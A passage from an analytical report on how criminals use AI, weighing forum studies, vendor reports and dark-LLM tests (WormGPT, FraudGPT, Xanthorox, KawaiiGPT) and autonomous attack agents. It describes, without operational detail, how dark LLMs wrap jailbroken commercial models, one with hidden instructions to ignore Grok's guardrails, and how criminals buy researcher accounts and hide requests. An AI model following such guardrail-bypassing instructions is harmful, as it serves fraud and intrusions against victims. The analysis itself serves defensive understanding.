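That result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models on public sale in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the operator had little to do except deal with stalled processes.

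The practice systems had no defenders watching them, so a real company would be a harder target. Hughes and his colleagues also warn that laboratory results are a poor guide to what criminals do, because well-equipped experts can make things work that the underground never could. That objection is weaker here, since the experiment needed only a commercial product and someone able to install it. If the forums were still full of frustrated beginners in July 2026, many of them may have lacked the persistence or interest to try such a tool, or may not have caught up yet. Only the last explanation would be a reason to expect rapid change.

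### Who is missing from the forums

The study covers forums that anyone can join. The researchers acknowledge that it gives little insight into invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations, or people who talk only in private. Professional ransomware crews are among the criminals it is least likely to have observed. Those who do post have reason to keep quiet about a method that works, because publicity attracts competitors and the police.

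The automated labels were another weakness. About 80% of the threads that the language model marked as relevant were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category. Two categories covered members who said AI had helped them overcome a barrier or had changed how they worked. With reliable labels, the researchers could have counted these claims, which bear directly on the dispute with Kaiser. Instead, they discarded the categories and read the threads themselves, so the finding about novices depends on their judgement.

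The researchers respond to the problem of silence by arguing that criminals sell what works. If AI had brought real gains, they would expect a visible trade in guides, adapted tools and services, like the trade that followed earlier innovations. A member who could demonstrate a repeatable method would win customers and prestige. The researchers also note that members talked freely about AI where it did help, such as with spam and bots, which makes the silence elsewhere more informative.

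The argument is strongest for things that criminals would profit more from selling than from keeping to themselves. A crew that had found a better way through corporate networks might earn far more by using it than by selling a guide. The researchers concede that some communities may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube, and most of the places Halcyon watched were Telegram channels. Trellix's attack planner, APEX AI, is the sort of product whose absence from the forums the researchers took as a bad sign for AI, though nobody has shown that it works.

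A fall in discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about automatically written articles declined steadily after an early peak, and the researchers took this as a sign of success, reasoning that people stop comparing notes once a method is established. They took the decline in talk of dark LLMs as a sign of failure. The content of the threads supports both readings, so both may be right, but a decline alone is consistent with either success or failure.

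A smaller study that covered more exclusive forums reached a similar conclusion. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Nearly half came from two forums that admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting. The study described criminal use of AI as still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators and considerable doubt about dark LLMs, some of which members dismissed as scams. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont predicted that scammers would profit from AI sooner than malware writers.

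Experienced criminals did show some interest in AI, however. One of the vetted forums opened a section for AI in March 2025 after members said they were falling behind, and participants elsewhere discussed agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. The study ended before Claude came into wide use on the forums. Dupont and colleagues also warned that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves and that some posters were probably undercover security analysts.

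Leaked private material avoids part of this problem because the people who wrote it were not addressing rivals. The security company KELA (2026) examined internal chats from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen. One member said he had vibe-coded a control panel in three days, but stressed that he still had to understand the AI's output and correct it by hand. He sounds like the skilled programmers in the Cambridge archive. The session records that Talos found fit the sceptical view less well, since they came from hackers of every skill level. However, criminals who leave their records exposed are probably less careful than others.

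## The case that mainstream models and AI agents matter more than dark web tools

People who hold the third view agree with Kaiser that AI is making crime more dangerous, and with Hughes and his colleagues that most dark LLMs are poor products. They see the danger in the commercial and open-weight models that everyone else uses, especially when capable criminals run them privately or turn them into AI agents.

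No single source makes the whole argument. Parts of it come from ReliaQuest, Flashpoint, Check Point, Google and TrendAI, all of which sell security products or services, and from the NCSC, which does not. These sources contradict each other on some points.

### Why criminals would rather misuse a model than build one

The clearest finding in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* was that most criminals wanted to get more out of existing models rather than build their own hacking systems, because this was cheaper, faster and more reliable. Members of a prominent Russian-language forum discussed why nobody had built a capable "AI hacker". Their main answer was that such a model would have to handle far more text at once than current models can, would still make things up, and would cost more than most criminals could afford.

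The RAND experiment, in which Claude Code solved a set of practice attacks for less than $20, suggests that the technical part of that answer is out of date. But the experiment supports the economic part, since anyone who can rent a system that good has little reason to pay for a worse one. ReliaQuest found custom AI builds offered for $1,500 to more than $8,000.

Criminals still have to choose between commercial and open-weight models. Commercial models give better answers but refuse more requests with each update, and one forum member complained that OpenAI's models had been "unusable for a long time now". ReliaQuest thought criminals were moving towards open-weight models, which are weaker but more predictable and often good enough.

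Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) drew on similar discussions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that criminals at every level of skill were trying to run models on their own machines but were disappointed with the results. Forum members estimated that a good private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive" but still found commercial ones useful. In tests published with a legitimate security-research program, commercial models wrote attack code that at least compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while the results from local models were "often broken".

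Timing may explain part of this disagreement, because Check Point covered only the first two months of 2026 and open-weight models may have improved since. Which view is right affects how much AI companies can do about misuse. Both companies agree that specialised criminal models are losing out. Check Point noted that earlier dark LLM services had largely failed to deliver what they promised.

Google reached a similar conclusion by examining Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model. The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular review of AI misuse by Google's threat intelligence group, found that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. This is stronger evidence than a forum complaint, although it concerns only one product.

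### A trade in access

Criminals who prefer mainstream models need accounts that will last. ReliaQuest found a market for such accounts that resembles the trade of initial access brokers. The most desirable accounts belong to programmes in which AI companies give verified security teams freer use of their models. One forum member called these the only stable option, and another claimed to have paid $500 for one. A seller then advertised them at $140 and raised the price to as much as $600, citing "high demand".

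ReliaQuest could not confirm that the seller had any accounts to sell, and some of these offers are probably frauds, given the rise in fake resale. The requests are more informative than the offers because they came from people who were ready to pay many times the price of a WormGPT subscription for a mainstream model with fewer restrictions. ReliaQuest saw WormGPT subscriptions advertised for as little as $15 a month.

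The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published by Gemini's developer, Google, describes how criminals in this trade register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and use intermediary software to hide who is making the requests. The report calls this infrastructure professional and says it enables misuse on a large scale. The infrastructure would also make a stolen or closed account easier to replace.

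Some criminals also want help connecting these models to their existing businesses. ReliaQuest found people hiring programmers to build face-swapping software and an AI call centre, and the call-centre post drew many offers. Kaiser had presented a finished call centre as a product, but in these posts criminals were commissioning their own. ReliaQuest saw this hiring as a sign of a growing labour market. The hiring fits the third view well because the buyers were paying for skill in building AI into a fraud rather than for a special criminal model.

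### What forum researchers cannot see

Flashpoint goes furthest in arguing that criminals now use AI privately. Its analysts used language-processing software on 3.9 petabytes of material from criminal forums and closed chat channels, and counted more than 22 million posts between January and June 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for crime. They concluded that criminals used to need public forums for advice and technical help, but many now know enough to run AI on their own machines. Flashpoint called the result a "visibility gap" for defenders. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), much of the tooling has disappeared from public view.

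If this is right, it weakens both Kaiser's evidence and that of her academic critics. People may stop posting once they no longer need help, so a busy forum may consist mostly of people still learning.

Flashpoint can't establish this from forum data alone. It monitors forums and chat channels but can't see what people do on private computers, so it had to infer where the missing activity went. It also used the gap to argue that organisations need intelligence from closed criminal communities, a product it sells. The 22 million posts are also hard to reconcile with a general retreat from public discussion, unless the people still posting are mostly sellers and beginners.

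Better evidence comes from criminals' mistakes. In January 2026 Check Point revealed VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling hacked Linux computers with more than 30 add-on functions. It was so well made that the researchers first attributed it to a team working for months. They then found planning documents the developer had accidentally exposed. One person had written detailed specifications and let a commercial coding agent from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, do most of the programming. The plan allowed 30 weeks for three teams, but the developer had more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week.

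Nothing in the finished malware had revealed the use of AI. Check Point Research contrasted this developer with the typical forum member, who asks a model for malware as if typing a query into a search engine. It believes capable users combine security knowledge with disciplined work and leave far fewer traces in open forums. VoidLink is not ransomware, but it shows that a skilled person can do a lot with a mainstream product without buying anything underground.

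Google's investigators found another case that had not shown up on the forums. In May they reported that prominent criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login step in a widely used administration program. Google helped the maker fix it and may have prevented the attack.

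Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find this flaw and to exploit it, a use of AI that Hughes and his colleagues had not seen on the forums. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are good signs that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw. To judge how the flaw was discovered, Google's analysts relied partly on its type, a logic error that language models are good at finding and older scanning tools tend to miss. They did not think the criminals had used Gemini, though Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

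There is also some evidence that criminals can avoid paying for the hardware to run private models by using someone else's account. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* described two cases from Google's research. In April an intruder rented powerful AI processors through a victim's cloud account, and a group linked to China ran a model on hacked cloud systems during a campaign against American medical institutions. The second group was state-linked, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary ransomware affiliate could do.

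These cases show that serious private use exists, but nobody knows how much. Investigators learn about it when a developer leaves files exposed or an attack goes wrong, and more careful criminals may be common or rare. Silence on the forums is consistent with almost any amount of hidden activity, so any argument that criminals are using AI privately depends on evidence from outside the forums.

### Agents and the speed of attacks

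The argument about agents rests mainly on Google's findings. In February, its analysts had seen someone advertise a tool for running autonomous agents but had no evidence of such capabilities in real use. By May, they had seen a group probably linked to China use agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

In September Google described a financially motivated attack. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot, a simple request and a set of prepared instructions to build and launch a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The job took less than six hours. The agents fixed errors as they arose, so the attacker did not have to direct each step. CyberInsider noted that Google found the software's speed and independence new, but not the technique. Google had not yet seen agents both discover unknown flaws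 and exploit them against real targets without human help.

The most recent edition appeared on 16 November. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) described the edition's main discovery, an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system studied software updates to identify the weaknesses they fixed, then wrote attacks and tried them on computers without the updates. Stolen data on the server suggests that the system had victims. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

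Slow updating has always helped ransomware gangs. If software can write an attack as soon as a fix appears, instead of days later, even organisations that update fairly quickly are exposed.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. A company with staff monitoring for intruders around the clock may therefore catch them. The noise is much less of a problem for the attacker at a small firm where nobody checks the alerts over the weekend.

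Google's investigators have better access to real intrusions than people who monitor forums, because its subsidiary Mandiant responds to them. But Google chooses which cases to publish, and it did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked. Its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promoted a product, Google AI Threat Defense. A few striking cases can show that autonomous attacks are possible outside a laboratory, but not that they are common enough to define an era.

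### Old weaknesses, found faster

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was more restrained than that headline. He told Matthews that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made the same point more forcefully when he launched the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reports him as saying that the danger had grown because attackers could now find and exploit, on an enormous scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne blamed "tech on the cheap", saying that organisations had kept obsolete systems running for one more year, postponed upgrades and given people access because it was convenient.

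On Horne's account, the harm AI does depends heavily on how many old weaknesses it can exploit. Kaiser focused on the tools criminals can buy, and Horne on the flaws their victims have not fixed. The two explanations are compatible, but Horne's has the advantage of not requiring criminals to have unusually good tools, since even a mediocre agent can try the same known flaw on many machines.

Even a familiar attack can overwhelm defenders if it reaches thousands of organisations in the same week, and Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". The zero-day that Google found in May is an exception to his rule, because there was not yet a fix for victims to install.

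### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The NCSC forecast that, by 2028, financially motivated hackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malicious software in attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as power stations, airports and hospitals. Poireault reported this as a forecast about ransomware. In the headline of its own press notice, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency left out the probability and described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

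The prediction would be easy to fulfill. "AI-powered" might mean malware that queries a language model while it runs, of which Google has already found several examples, or simply malware that a criminal wrote with a coding assistant. A single attack on one hospital could make the prediction true, even if attacks on hospitals became little more frequent or severe. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a more useful general claim, that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale.

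Horne said in an earlier lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported the forecast. The two forecasts concern different events, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" does not show that the agency became more worried. The earlier forecast is harder to satisfy because it requires attacks "at scale".

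Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at TrendAI, expects a bigger and earlier change. Speaking in Dublin on 11 November 2026, he called ransomware "pretty stagnant and boring for the past couple of years". Gangs had used AI to find the most valuable data in a victim's network, and some had chatbots handle the start of negotiations, but the basic process had stayed the same, from buying access to threatening to publish stolen files. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*, Coker (2026) reported McArdle's prediction that AI would transform the business in 2027. McArdle called what gangs had done so far "a drop in the ocean" by comparison.

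McArdle expects initial access brokers to be affected first. Agent frameworks such as ARTEX can find and exploit weak machines quickly, so affiliates will have less reason to pay brokers for entry. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), guidance published on 30 October, had already linked ARTEX and similar programs to "machine-speed intrusions". McArdle thinks brokers will respond by selling deeper access, with more powerful accounts inside the victim's network.

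Prices have begun to drop, as he predicts. Flashpoint found that the average price of initial access had fallen by 69%, to $439, and attributed this to automated tools for breaking in. But a glut of stolen logins could also lower prices, even without AI. Password-stealing malware collected 1.7 billion credentials and similar records in the first half of 2026, according to the same research.

McArdle also predicted an "inflection point" during 2027, after which gangs would increasingly sell stolen data as well as use it for extortion, because AI can pick out what buyers want. He expects more ransomware groups to appear and the largest ones to take over smaller rivals for their technology or affiliates. These predictions are specific enough to check at the end of 2027. His remark that every misconfigured or vulnerable machine on the internet "will be compromised" is not a serious estimate,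 and he works for a company that sells protection against such attacks.

### Common ground with Kaiser

The third view is closest to Kaiser's on what criminals buy. Jailbroken and stolen AI services were the largest of her four categories, and ReliaQuest and Google both found a busy trade in access to the same mainstream models. The NCSC had also agreed with her about the direction of change, judging in an assessment of the years up to 2027 that the spread of AI tools would "highly likely" give more people and groups the means to break into computer systems.

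Kaiser expects AI to help novices far more than professionals, but Check Point's evidence suggests that professionals gain most, since VoidLink's developer knew a great deal about security before the coding agent wrote any code. Those who hold the third view disagree among themselves on this point. Google warned that agents could let criminals with limited expertise carry out attacks. Flashpoint went further, describing widely available, ready-made criminal models that unskilled attackers could use immediately. Flashpoint's account is close to Kaiser's position and hard to reconcile with Check Point's finding that private models still disappoint the people who run them.

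They also differ on how well AI-run attacks work. In April Kaiser had judged the known examples unreliable and easy for security software to recognise. The noisy traces Otto described fit her view that the attacks are easy to recognise, but Google's later cases count against her view that they are unreliable. Kaiser also doubted that AI explains the speed of recent ransomware attacks. The six-hour password theft does not refute those doubts, since it was a different kind of crime, but it makes them a less reliable guide to the next few years.

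The distinction affects where to look for criminal use of AI. Halcyon can watch the Telegram market for stolen Claude accounts, but it would find no trace there of a criminal who subscribes to the same model under a false name.

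## What post counts and sellers' advertisements can prove

Even for the markets Halcyon did watch, the rise from 38 posts in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026 is hard to interpret, although the arithmetic is correct. February had about 39 times as many posts as December, an increase of 3,810%, which matches the percentage in Infosecurity Magazine.

The percentage is so large mainly because December's count was so small. Halcyon watched 102 channels, forums and markets and found 38 posts that month, or roughly one for every three venues. If its analysts had missed another 38 posts in December, the true growth would have been 20-fold instead of 39-fold, whereas missing 38 in February would have raised the result only to 40-fold. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well Halcyon searched in December.

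Kaiser spoke in June, but press reports of her talk give no figures for January or for March to May, so February could have been part of a continuing rise or an isolated spike. Comparing two points can mislead even when both are correct. The security company Group-IB, whose white paper on criminal AI includes several post counts, highlighted a 176% rise in posts about using AI to abuse APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The count rose from 778 in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,146 a year later, but had dropped to 1,050 by the third quarter of 2025. Group-IB published the counts for all seven quarters, so readers can see the drop.

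### What else could have raised the number

Press reports differ on what Halcyon counted. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of posts mentioning AI-powered tools, Computer Weekly of posts about AI, and CSO Online of "AI utility posts", which sounds more like offers of working tools. A forum post complaining about ChatGPT would count as a post about AI but probably not as an "AI utility post".

The count also depends on the search terms. If the analysts added new product names to their list in January but didn't search December again with the longer list, part of the rise would come from the added terms rather than from any change in what criminals did. A few terms can also produce most of the matches. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, the study of the dark web forum Dread, three of the 32 search terms ("ChatGPT", "LLM" and "deepfake") produced 812 of the 1,458 matches.

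The choice of channels could have had a larger effect. If Halcyon picked its 77 Telegram channels in early 2026 because they were selling AI tools, some may not have existed in December, and others may have been selling something else then. Such a sample would show rapid growth even if the trade as a whole was flat. Collecting old posts afterwards would also exaggerate growth, because sellers and Telegram would have had more time to delete the older ones.

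Copied advertisements can also inflate a post count. In an invented example, one seller posts an advertisement by hand in two channels in December. In January the seller sets up a bot, which posts the same advertisement in 15 channels every day in February. The count rises from 2 in December to 420 in February, although there is still one seller with one product. Four such sellers would produce more posts than Halcyon found in all of February.

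Real sellers do some of this. Kaiser herself described automated distribution and selling through several channels at once as normal in this market. The security company LevelBlue found that WormGPT's original seller advertised on two forums in 2023. In April 2026 Sophos found a forum post, about a program for disguising malware, that was nearly identical to a post on the social network X from the day before. Sophos also reported that the developer of APEX AI, the attack planner that Trellix examined, offered forum members $50 for tools they made and shared, which is an inexpensive way to fill a forum with posts about AI.

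Halcyon may have avoided all these problems by removing duplicates and keeping its list of channels fixed. The problems are also unlikely to explain the whole rise. If copying, new channels and new search terms had together inflated the ratio tenfold, posts would still have almost quadrupled in two months, and the Cambridge researchers saw about that much growth in their own archive in 2026. Talk of AI tools probably did grow sharply early in the year, but nobody outside Halcyon can calculate by how much.

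### Why December looks so empty

Kaiser's remark that forums had hardly mentioned AI hacking tools before 2026 is hard to reconcile with other archives. Around the time the first WormGPT closed in 2023, Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* examined discussions of language models on four criminal forums. The Cambridge researchers had found tens of thousands of matching threads before Halcyon's December count began.

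Flashpoint, which counted more than 22 million posts about criminal AI in the first half of 2026, appears to have seen a surge earlier than Halcyon did. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by an AI model, reported that Flashpoint's count of AI mentions on criminal forums rose from about 362,000 in November 2025 to over six million in December. If that is right, Flashpoint recorded millions of mentions in the same month that Halcyon recorded 38 posts. A 16-fold rise in one month also raises the same questions about data collection as Halcyon's surge.

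Group-IB's long-run count is the most useful check because it lists each of the seven years it covers. The company searched dark web forums for topics with AI terms in the title and counted opening posts and replies separately.

| Year | Opening posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,017 | 24,872 |
| 2020 | 6,021 | 29,190 |
| 2021 | 3,757 | 23,390 |
| 2022 | 4,592 | 43,516 |
| 2023 | 24,084 | 315,650 |
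| 2024 | 26,134 | 279,105 |
| 2025 | 23,621 | 298,231 |

Group-IB's headline figure is a 371% rise in opening posts since 2019. Nearly all of that happened in a single step between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The numbers have been roughly level since then, and 2025 had about 10% fewer new topics than 2024. (The company's press summary, Group-IB's own announcement of the white paper, gives the rise in replies as 1,199%. The correct figure is 1,099%, because there were 12 times as many replies in 2025 as in 2019, not 13 times.)

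In 2025, dark web users opened almost 2,000 topics a month with AI in the title. Halcyon must have counted something much narrower than talk about AI, perhaps only offers of AI tools in places where such offers were new. If so, Kaiser could be right about those places, but her statement isn't true of criminal forums in general. Group-IB's series can't rule out a surge in 2026 because it ends just before Halcyon's February figure.

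Group-IB also tried to count sellers, which is more relevant to Kaiser's argument. It collected more than 300 posts from 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned both deepfakes and KYC checks, and counted the usernames used to post them. It found 7 in 2022, 15 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 53 by September 2025. That makes at most 125 different usernames, and one person can use several, so there may be even fewer sellers. Still, the count rose every year, which is decent evidence that more people are selling ways around identity checks and that the growth began well before 2026.

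### AI as a share of the conversation

Raw totals also rise whenever a forum gets busier. Megha Sundriyal and four colleagues avoided this problem in their Dread study by reporting AI talk as a share of everything members wrote. Dread is one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web, and works much like Reddit. The researchers studied nine of its communities, which cover the stages of a fraud from hacking tools and stolen cards to forged documents, banks and money laundering. They copied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

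Only 1,102 of these, or 0.30%, contained any of the AI terms. They averaged 1.4 a month before ChatGPT appeared and, by the researchers' calculation, 29.1 a month afterwards. The researchers divided the later total by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, so the rate should be about 26.8. Even at the corrected rate, discussion of AI grew nearly 19-fold but remained a very small part of the total.

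Mentions of AI were also concentrated in the hacking community, which produced 682 of the 1,102, or 62%. The banking community, where the researchers placed the carrying out of fraud, produced three, and the laundering community produced five. Those two communities are small, but at the average rate for all nine communities they would have produced about 19 and 33 mentions. AI first came up in the banking community in May 2024. It first came up in the laundering community in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

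Sundriyal and colleagues also checked whether AI threads drew unusual attention. In the hacking community, AI threads got about as many replies as other threads. In the stolen-card communities, where AI was a rarer subject, they got a median of eight replies, against four for other threads. The researchers thought the extra replies looked like a novelty effect, which wears off once a subject becomes familiar. A lively thread about a new AI tool is therefore not evidence that people are using it.

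Named dark LLMs such as WormGPT and FraudGPT came up 109 times in eight years. The researchers found no evidence that these products had substantially changed how people carry out fraud or launder the proceeds. They couldn't tell whether AI was of little use to working fraudsters, had not yet reached them, or was something they preferred not to discuss.

However, Dread is a poor test of Halcyon's particular claim. The study is about fraud and contains little about ransomware. It left out the communities that online drug and fraud markets use for customer support, and Dread does not handle sales itself, so the sample contains more conversation than advertising. The data also end in January 2026, a month before the figure in Kaiser's headline. A burst of advertisements on Telegram in February could have occurred without appearing on Dread.

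### The many lives of WormGPT

WormGPT, which Kaiser called the market leader, shows how little a buyer or a researcher can learn from a well-known name. Simonovich (2025) traced its history for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*. A Portuguese programmer announced WormGPT on the website Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. It generally cost €60 to €100 a month, or around €5,000 for a private installation.

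The original WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe* reported that the programmer had trained GPT-J further on malware code, phishing templates and compromised business emails. WormGPT was therefore a public model with extra training, although Infosecurity Magazine's report of the keynote gives it as an example of a system built from scratch.

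On 8 August 2023 Krebs on Security (2023) published an interview with the programmer. He said that about 200 customers had paid and that his product had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. By then he had blocked several subjects, including ransomware, and was planning to present the service as uncensored rather than criminal. But he was still telling forum members that it could write malware almost no antivirus program would catch. The service closed the day the interview was published, and its makers blamed the publicity.

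The first WormGPT lasted about two months after its release, had a couple of hundred customers and eventually banned questions about ransomware. New sellers used its name to advertise their own tools on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025, and a "WormGPT 4" went on sale in September 2025 at $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access. In 2026 the operators of the largest channel announced that their latest version would be free. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that the modern variants share no code with the original.

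The operators of one website using a version of the name are seeking investment and claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review for TrendAI. Ciancaglini and Sancho, who wrote the review, doubted the figure and were still looking into it.

Kaiser sees the free version as a way to draw in beginners, and it may well do that. The price fell from €60 or more to nothing in three years, which may also mean that sellers are struggling to charge for something so easy to copy. Mentions of WormGPT can't be added up as though they referred to one product, because one might concern a working chatbot and another a scam that shares only its name.

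### What happened when researchers tried the products

Several security companies have gone beyond reading the advertisements. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes the team's attempt to get access to FraudGPT, another dark LLM that became well known in 2023. After long negotiations, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency for software that would supposedly get past the login page. Cisco Talos concluded that there was no working product, and other would-be buyers reported the same scam.

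Rapid7, however, called FraudGPT a "staple of the underground economy" in June 2026 and described how buyers use it to run a whole fraud, from fake web pages to scam scripts. This account and Talos's could both be true if different sellers use the name. But Talos reported what happened when it tried to buy the product, while Rapid7 described no purchase or test, so Rapid7's account of what buyers do deserves less weight.

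Simonovich gained access to two of the later WormGPTs, both Telegram chatbots. When he asked, each wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. He then got them to reveal what they were running on. One named Grok in its reply, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its hidden instructions were to ignore Grok's guardrails. The other's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and that chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. A chatbot's answer about which model it runs on can be wrong, so the hidden instructions and matching details are better evidence than the answers alone.

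Ciancaglini and Sancho, like Google, found strong signs that Xanthorox relies on mainstream models, although its makers charge $300 a month for a service that supposedly runs on their own computers. They saw no home-made criminal models in the market. They thought the mainstream model behind Xanthorox was more powerful than any uncensored model that people can download and run themselves, so customers may be getting a useful service that is falsely described.

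Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two dark LLMs. When asked for a program to lock every PDF file on a Windows computer, WormGPT 4 wrote one that worked and included an optional function for sending data out. It also wrote a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline. KawaiiGPT, which is free and took less than five minutes to set up, wrote phishing messages and simple scripts for moving between machines and stealing email.

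These results support Kaiser's view most strongly, since an inexperienced person could get working code within minutes. But Unit 42 called the code rudimentary. Its head of threat research said that most of it would need manual changes or standard security software would block it immediately, according to Red Hot Cyber. The file-locking program is also only a small part of a ransomware attack, and such programs were already cheap to buy or rent.

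Unit 42 said its analysis confirmed that attackers were "actively using" malicious LLMs, but its tests showed only that two products respond to requests. The user numbers it cited were small, with 571 subscribers to WormGPT 4's Telegram channel and just over 500 registered users of KawaiiGPT, according to that tool's maker. None of those people had necessarily attacked anyone.

The examiners also disagree about what KawaiiGPT is. Unit 42 introduced it as a purpose-built malicious model but left open whether the maker's claim to have built it specially was true. Ciancaglini and Sancho described it as a wrapper, a program that passes the user's questions to other companies' models, in this case DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. The difference matters because those companies can cut off a wrapper.

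Group-IB found a possible exception in Nytheon AI. The company confirmed that this chatbot worked and had no restrictions, and described it as running on its operators' own servers, reachable through Tor. The sellers say they combined several open-weight models. If so, Nytheon AI is not a new model, but no AI company could switch it off. Group-IB knew of at least three sellers of such services and estimated that together they had more than 1,000 customers. The business is real but small compared with the 298,231 replies that forum users wrote on AI topics in 2025.

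Poor quality does not necessarily stop sales. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of an earlier academic study, reports that such services were mostly not very effective at producing malicious code and phishing material, but that one of them took in more than $28,000 in two months. Sales figures would therefore show demand, but not whether the buyers got anything useful.

Most of these examinations date from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what the products can do now. A wrapper improves whenever the model behind it does, without any work by the seller. A WormGPT that wrote crude scripts in 2025 might write much better ones after its operator switched to a 2026 model. But anyone using that model directly would get the same improvement, and none of the examiners measured how much better a customer did with a dark LLM than with a free alternative.

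### Buyers who need help

In 2026 Sophos found a "knowledge gap" among forum members, who were asking each other about everything from basic setup to using AI in an attack. New sections for such questions kept opening. From January onwards Sophos also saw more offers to hire or work with people who could use AI on others' behalf. Recruiters who had previously looked for programmers and con artists were now advertising for specialists in writing AI prompts.

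The hiring of specialists counts against the idea that a cheap subscription is enough to make someone a cybercriminal, since there would then be little reason to pay a specialist. But a lack of know-how may be temporary, and a forum full of tutorials and experienced users is a good place to learn. The hiring also suggests that some criminals expect AI to earn them more than a specialist costs.

In one advertisement that Sophos collected, a seller offered an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for testing a company's defences that criminals have long misused. The new version could connect to Claude. Sophos thought that such additions mainly brought convenience and automation, and that sellers were using the fashion for AI agents to stand out. A count of AI advertisements would include this one because of the Claude connection, although most of the product was old.

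### How 92% became "over 90%"

Kaiser's most impressive figure for a product's effectiveness also came from an advertisement. The seller claimed 92% success against KYC checks. Computer Weekly reported this as "over 90%" without mentioning KYC checks, right after a sentence about cloned voices, and added that three seconds of audio are enough to make "these deepfakes". A reader would naturally conclude that more than 90% of cloned voices fool the person who hears them, which the seller never claimed.

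Even as a claim about one product, 92% means little unless the seller explains what was counted. It could be 23 successes in 25 tries against a single weak service, or the share of customers who eventually succeeded. Suppose a tool succeeds in only 40% of attempts and each customer can try five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. About 92% of customers would then succeed at least once, and the seller could advertise that figure as the success rate even though most attempts fail.

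Repeated attempts seem to be normal. In a period ending in August 2025, Group-IB helped one financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to pass its loan application checks with deepfake photographs. They came from a small number of devices, with dozens of attempts from each. This is much better evidence that criminals use such tools than any advertisement is. It still does not give a success rate, because Group-IB could count only the attempts it detected and may have missed the most successful ones.

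The same case suggests that a success rate would soon go out of date, because a tool that beat the institution's checks in October 2024 might have been useless by late December. Group-IB introduced new ways of detecting deepfakes there at the end of November, and the number of new devices it linked to deepfakes fell from 64 that month to 2 in December. However, some fraudsters may have found ways to avoid detection, and Group-IB sells this protection and chose the example.

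The claim about three seconds of audio is more believable. Ciancaglini and Sancho also wrote that a few seconds are enough for a convincing voice, and Group-IB put the figure at ten. Group-IB and the broadcaster Channel News Asia cloned a journalist's voice with a publicly available service. Group-IB also cites a finance worker in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. These cases show that cloning is easy and that a fake can cause a very large loss, but not how often fakes succeed, since failed attempts rarely make the news. How well a cloned voice fools a colleague is also no measure of how well a fake face gets past a bank's software.

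### The data that would settle it

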